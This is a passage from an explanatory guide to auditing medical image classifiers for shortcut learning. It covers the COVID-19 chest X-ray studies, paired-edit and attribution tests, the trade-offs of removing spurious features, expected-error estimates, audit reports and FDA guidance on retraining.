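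Dataset I resembles the data the earlier teams used. All its positive images come from one collection and all its negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the collections correlates perfectly with the label. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school, that this "worst-case confounding" lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. Dataset II also combines two collections, but they come from the same region and one research team published both, so the researchers expected fewer spurious cues.

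Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from it but lost half their performance on Dataset II. If "half" refers to the margin above chance, an AUC of 1.0 would fall to 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own test images and poorly on Dataset I, so the common region had not solved the problem.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested other explanations for the drop. Performance fell just as much for simpler models and for networks trained with a simpler set of labels. The meaning of "positive" also differed between the datasets. X-rays published in papers probably show visible signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

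The attribution maps were made with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The impossibility theorem applies to this family of methods, so the paper goes too far when it says they are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones.

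The researchers also trained a pair of generators. One turned negative X-rays into images that looked like positive ones, and the other did the reverse. Training penalized the pair when converting an image and then converting it back failed to recover the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also often added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the new class. This shows that the changes together are enough to switch the classifiers' answer, but not which of them were responsible.

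To separate these, DeGrave and colleagues edited individual X-rays by hand and measured the change in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. As a control, they replaced 1,000 random patches of the same size. The last column below follows from their published p-values.

| Edit | Change in log odds | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
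|---|---|---|---|
| Marker from a positive image placed on a negative one | +13.85 | multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Marker from a negative image placed on a positive one | −5.63 | divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved to the top corners of a negative image | +6.57 | multiplied by about 710 | 4 of 1,000 |

Each row describes one edited image, so the table shows that a marker can have a huge effect but not how often it does. A spurious score computed over several hundred images would have shown that too.

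The drop on the other dataset could have come from unfamiliar images, and the maps might have highlighted the markers just because they were conspicuous. The edits rule out conspicuousness as the whole explanation, because they changed the output far more than nearly all the random patches did. The average images also show that markers and positioning differ systematically between the four collections. Together, these results make it likely that the networks had learned to use markers and positioning, and that this contributed to the drop.

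The combined results also cast doubt on the performance that remained on the external test. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well in both datasets, and both had the same difference in patients' positions, so a classifier could use these cues and still do well on that test. Someone who ran only the external test would have attributed all the remaining performance to signs of disease.

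DeGrave and colleagues showed that some shortcuts could work in both datasets, but they did not measure how much of the external performance came from these shortcuts. Their conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of COVID-19 therefore goes further than their evidence.

### What each check can support

In the table, a positive result is one that points towards a shortcut.

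| Check | A positive result supports | A negative result supports | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often cue and label go together | A shortcut is available if the model can detect the cue | The cue alone doesn't predict the label in these data | A correlation in the data proves that the model uses it |
| Predicting the cue from pixels or features | The pixels or features contain the cue | This predictor could not find the cue | Whatever a network encodes, it uses |
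| Baseline with the intended feature hidden | The rest of the image predicts the label | This baseline found little outside the hidden area | The complete model gets its accuracy the same way |
| Controlled test set | Accuracy depends on the cue or on something that varies with it | The cue matters little while the other cues are available | The cue caused the whole drop |
| Cue-conflict images | The model follows the unwanted cue when the two disagree | The intended cue wins in these images | The preferred cue is the only one the model uses |
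| Paired edit with a control | The output depends on the cue in these images | This particular edit has little effect in these images | No change means that the model never uses the cue |
| Suppression test | The model needs this kind of cue, or the edit disturbs it in another way | Enough evidence remains after the edit | The edit that costs most accuracy identifies the most important cue |
| Attribution map | The highlighted region is worth testing | Very little | The bright region is the reason for the answer |
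| Search for unnamed cues | There is a new candidate to test | The search found none of the kinds of cue it can detect | The model has no shortcuts |

A test may also find no significant drop in performance because it used too few images. Zech and colleagues trained one pneumonia network only on X-rays from Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai, 0.717 at the NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. Only the drop at the NIH was statistically significant. The confidence interval for Indiana ran from 0.674 to 0.838, so it included both the Mount Sinai score and the NIH score. An auditor with only the Indiana images might have reported that the network generalised, although the test was too small to show whether it did.

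### A map highlights a tag, but removing it changes nothing

Suppose the maps for a pneumonia classifier highlight a hospital tag, but the predicted labels stay the same when the auditor paints over it. The maps may well be wrong, because they tend to highlight conspicuous objects, but before concluding that, she should check whether her test could have missed an effect.

A researcher should first look at the change in log odds instead of the label or the probability. Suppose a model assigns pneumonia log odds of 9.2 on an X-ray, which is a probability of 99.99%. If removing a tag from the image lowers the log odds by 3, the probability falls only to 99.8%, but the odds fall by a factor of 20. The tag might decide the model's answer on an X-ray with weaker evidence of pneumonia.

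The model may also use a second cue as a substitute for the first. Suppose tagged images usually have a dark border too, and the model adds 3 to the log odds if it detects a tag, a border or both. Removing only the tag or only the border from an image with both then changes nothing. To detect this, the auditor runs the model on four versions of each image: with both cues, with only the tag, with only the border, and with neither. She should also paste the tag into images that originally had neither cue.

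The edit may have failed to remove the cue. If the model responds to a bright rectangle in the corner, replacing the tag with a grey rectangle might leave the part of the cue that the model uses. Filling the area with texture from the surrounding image, and then trying a second kind of fill, would help to check this.

If the log odds hardly change in any of these tests, the auditor should give the edits more weight than the map, because the edits measure reliance directly. Maps from a comparison model that doesn't use the tag can help confirm that the original map was a false alarm. The auditor should still report both results and say which images she tested, since the tag might matter on images unlike these.

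### Accuracy falls, but no single edit explains it

The opposite problem arises when a classifier does much worse at a new hospital, but editing the tags, tubes and borders one at a time barely changes its output. There may be no shortcut. The new images could be blurrier, the patients could have milder disease, or the doctors could use a different definition of the label. The auditor should check these explanations first, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they relabelled the Spanish X-rays. A radiologist who reads a sample from each hospital, without knowing which is which, can help show whether the new images are harder to read.

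Ruling out a few alternative explanations doesn't prove that shortcuts cause the rest of the drop. A network that uses only the lungs in the image could also fail at a new hospital if the machines there render lung tissue differently. It would then be failing to generalise without using a spurious cue.

The shortcut may also affect the whole image, so that no local edit removes it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* introduces "shortcut detectives", networks that are each trained to respond to one known property, such as sharpness. The researchers ran them on COVID-19 datasets. If a detective separated positive from negative images, its property was available as a shortcut. They found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. An auditor who suspects such a cue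 can adjust the contrast and sharpness of the new images to match the old ones, then measure how much accuracy recovers. She also needs to apply the same processing to some of the old images as a control.

Several weak cues can also add up. If five cues each change the log odds by 0.5, none will switch many answers alone, but together they change the odds by a factor of about 12. The tester can check for this by editing all the suspected cues at once and then restoring them one by one. If the cues interact, the measured effect of each depends on the order in which they are restored, so the tester should try more than one order.

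If the edits reproduce only part of the drop, the report should give the size of the whole drop and of that part, and call the rest unexplained rather than attribute it to shortcuts. The classifier is still unreliable at the new hospital, whatever the cause.

### Who decides that a cue is spurious

No measurement can settle whether a cue is legitimate. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* formally defines a spurious correlation relative to a set of relevant features that someone has already chosen. The survey also rejects an earlier definition that counted only non-predictive features as spurious, because a spurious cue can predict the label perfectly. In the COVID-19 datasets, for example, the collection an image came from perfectly predicted its label.

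A model may have good reason to use context. Radiologists consider a patient's age and medical history, and a model that ignores such information may make more mistakes. Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing a cue can lower accuracy even when the other features fully determine the answer.

A simplified version of their example shows how. Suppose the right answer is always 2*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are legitimate features, and the cue equals *a* + *b*. The only training example has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the cue is 1 and the answer is 2. Many rules fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights:

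- Without the cue, it picks 2*a*, with a sum of 4.
- With the cue, it picks *a* + cue, with a sum of 1 + 1 = 2.

Since the cue equals *a* + *b*, the rule with the cue equals 2*a* + *b*. This is closer to the right answer than 2*a*, which ignores *b*. But if the cue were *a* − *b*, the same rule would equal 2*a* − *b*, which is worse than ignoring *b*. Whether removing the cue helps therefore depends on how it relates to features that the training data didn't cover, and on how much those features vary in the group being tested.

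Khani and Liang found the same mixture in a network that predicts whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick. They trained one version on the photograph plus a separate input saying whether the person wears earrings, and another on the photograph alone:

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings input | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
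| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered average accuracy by one point. Accuracy rose for people who wore only one of the two and fell for everyone else. The second network could still use earrings in the photograph, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it didn't use them at all.

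When Khani and Liang hid identity terms from a program that detects toxic comments, its accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments containing the word "gay" but fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing the same word. The change reduced false accusations against people who mention being gay, but it also let more abuse through.

Relying on context is hardest to justify when the cue results from an earlier decision. A chest drain is good evidence of a collapsed lung because a doctor has already found and treated the collapse, so a detector that relies on drains works best on the patients who need it least. Context can also count twice. If a network infers a patient's age from the X-ray and the doctor then adjusts the network's output for age, age has more influence than the doctor intended. A correlation that helps at one hospital may also disappear at another.

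The loss in accuracy can also vary. Khani and Liang used only 1,000 labelled photographs, and in a separate experiment with handwritten digits, the loss shrank as they added training data. They also used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without that input on the enlarged set. The new network reached 83.2% accuracy, recovering most of the lost percentage point.

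The people who decide whether a cue is legitimate context should include those who will act on the output and those whom its errors affect, such as doctors and patients. Developers shouldn't decide alone, because a generous definition of legitimate context makes their model look better. The group can ask whether the cue will be available when someone needs the answer, and whether it will still be linked to the label where the model is used. If people still disagree, the auditor can report accuracy with and without the cue for each group, and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for using the model.

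### From reliance to expected errors

No single cut-off separates acceptable from unacceptable reliance. Adebayo and colleagues chose 0.85 and 0.1 for the spurious score to give clear cases for an experiment. In practice, the harm depends on how often the cue appears on the wrong class, how serious a mistake would be, and whether anyone checks the answer. A high spurious score for a tag may do little harm at a hospital that never uses the tag, but even a low score could be dangerous in an emergency ward where every patient's image has one.

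To estimate the harm, the auditor multiplies the error rate in each combination of label and cue by the share of images expected in that combination, and adds up the results:

expected error = sum of (share of images in the cell × error rate in the cell)

The lipstick figures show what happens when a cue becomes more common. Take 1,000 people, of whom 554 wear no lipstick. In the original data, 34 of these 554 wear earrings. Suppose this number rises and the proportions among lipstick wearers stay the same:

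| People with earrings but no lipstick | Errors with earrings input | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 34 (original data) | 165 | 175 |
| 68 | 183 | 183 |
| 166 | 234 | 205 |

For the top row, the network with the earrings input makes 520 × 0.146 + 34 × 0.667 + 288 × 0.204 + 158 × 0.050 = 165 errors. It does better than the network without the input on the original data, but the advantage disappears once 68 of the people without lipstick (about 12%) wear earrings. An auditor who expects a higher figure should prefer the network without the input if all mistakes are equally serious. If false alarms and missed cases are not equally serious, she should weight each accordingly before adding them.

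The calculation assumes that the error rate in each cell stays the same, which depends on why the cue became more common. The network with the earrings input misclassified 66.7% of people who wore earrings but no lipstick. These people may also differ from the others in hair, make-up or pose. For people who wore neither, Khani and Liang switched only the earrings input and checked whether the answer stayed correct, which gave an error rate of 41.3%. If earrings came into fashion among people who hadn't worn them before, 41.3% would be the better estimate for the 132 new wearers in the bottom row, and the total would be about 200 errors instead of 234. Paired edits like this one are suitable when only the cue changes, but if the people themselves are different, the cell error rates are more suitable.

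### What to put in the report

A reader should be able to repeat the audit and see what it left out. The report needs at least:

- the intended solution, who agreed to it, and when
- every candidate cue the auditor considered, including those she dismissed, with the reason
- every test she ran, including those that found nothing
- the number of images in each cell, with an interval for each accuracy
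- the control edits and comparison models, with their results
- the exact model version, the image processing in front of it, and the score at which it gives a positive answer
- the cues she did not test, and why

Readers need the complete list of tests to allow for results that look like shortcuts by chance. If an auditor tests 20 independent cues that the model doesn't use, and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

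A useful entry gives counts instead of a verdict. For the earlier invented audit of hand X-rays, it might read: "In version 2.1, adding the hospital tag switched 430 of 500 untagged images to 'pre-puberty'. A blank patch in the same place switched 15. We did not test tags from other hospitals or differences in contrast between machines." A hospital with different machines can see from the last sentence that the audit doesn't cover its case.

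*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* recommends a full analysis of the data before anyone trains a model, so that developers can deal with problems such as text annotations and differences in patient positioning. The results of that analysis also belong in the report, because they show where the list of candidate shortcuts came from.

### What the US regulator asks for

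The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including software that interprets images. The FDA's draft recommendations on what manufacturers should submit, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), warn that many models rely on correlations that may not correspond to biologically plausible mechanisms, which is close to a description of shortcut learning. They recommend using representative data and evaluating performance across subgroups to control bias.

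According to Mondaq's *AI may make your device more efficient*, the subgroups should generally include sex, age, race and ethnicity, clinical site, the equipment that produced the data, and other relevant confounding factors. Many shortcuts come from the last three.

Results by site can reveal a shortcut that an overall score hides. The rule that rated every Mount Sinai X-ray as more suspicious than every NIH one had an overall AUC of 0.861. Within either hospital, it gave every image the same score, so its AUC there was exactly 0.5. This analysis can't be done on the two collections in Dataset I of the COVID-19 audit, because each contains only one class. If a manufacturer can't report results by site for this reason, there is a serious problem with the data.

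A subgroup analysis compares different patients, so it has the same weakness as any controlled test set. It also can't detect a cue that nobody recorded, such as a marker that technicians at one hospital use only for very ill patients. Paired edits and planted-cue controls would reveal more than subgroup results. The FDA's draft is not binding, so it doesn't require manufacturers to run any of these tests, and it allows other approaches that satisfy the law.

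The document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising it is one of the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Even the final version will describe the agency's current thinking rather than create legal duties.

### Testing again after retraining

An audit applies to one trained model. Training starts from random values and usually processes the images in random order, so the same procedure can produce models that rely on different cues. DeGrave makes this point in Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, and his team audited hundreds of models to account for this variation. If a company plans to retrain regularly, the auditor should test several models trained with the same procedure and report the range of results as well as the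 average.

Retraining a classifier to remove one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, as in the Whac-A-Mole experiments. When Khani and Liang removed hair colour as an input to the lipstick network, the accuracy lost by switching the earrings input rose slightly, from 15.4 to 16.8 points. Retesting therefore has to cover every cue on the list.

The auditor should keep some test images from the developers, because if they choose a model by its results on the audit images, it may have scored well by chance. She can also run the old and new versions on the same reserved images and count the answers that changed, which is more sensitive than comparing two accuracy figures.

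US rules already provide a place to specify such tests. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers changes that a manufacturer plans before a device goes on sale. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. If a plan allows retraining but assesses only average accuracy, a new shortcut could go undetected, so the assessment should include the controlled test sets and paired edits from the original audit, with limits set in advance.

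A model can also need retesting even if nobody has retrained it. The FDA warns in its draft that changes in the systems that supply a device's data can affect its performance without users noticing. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine that prints its own tag on images, the model's parameters stay the same, but the old audit included no images with that tag.
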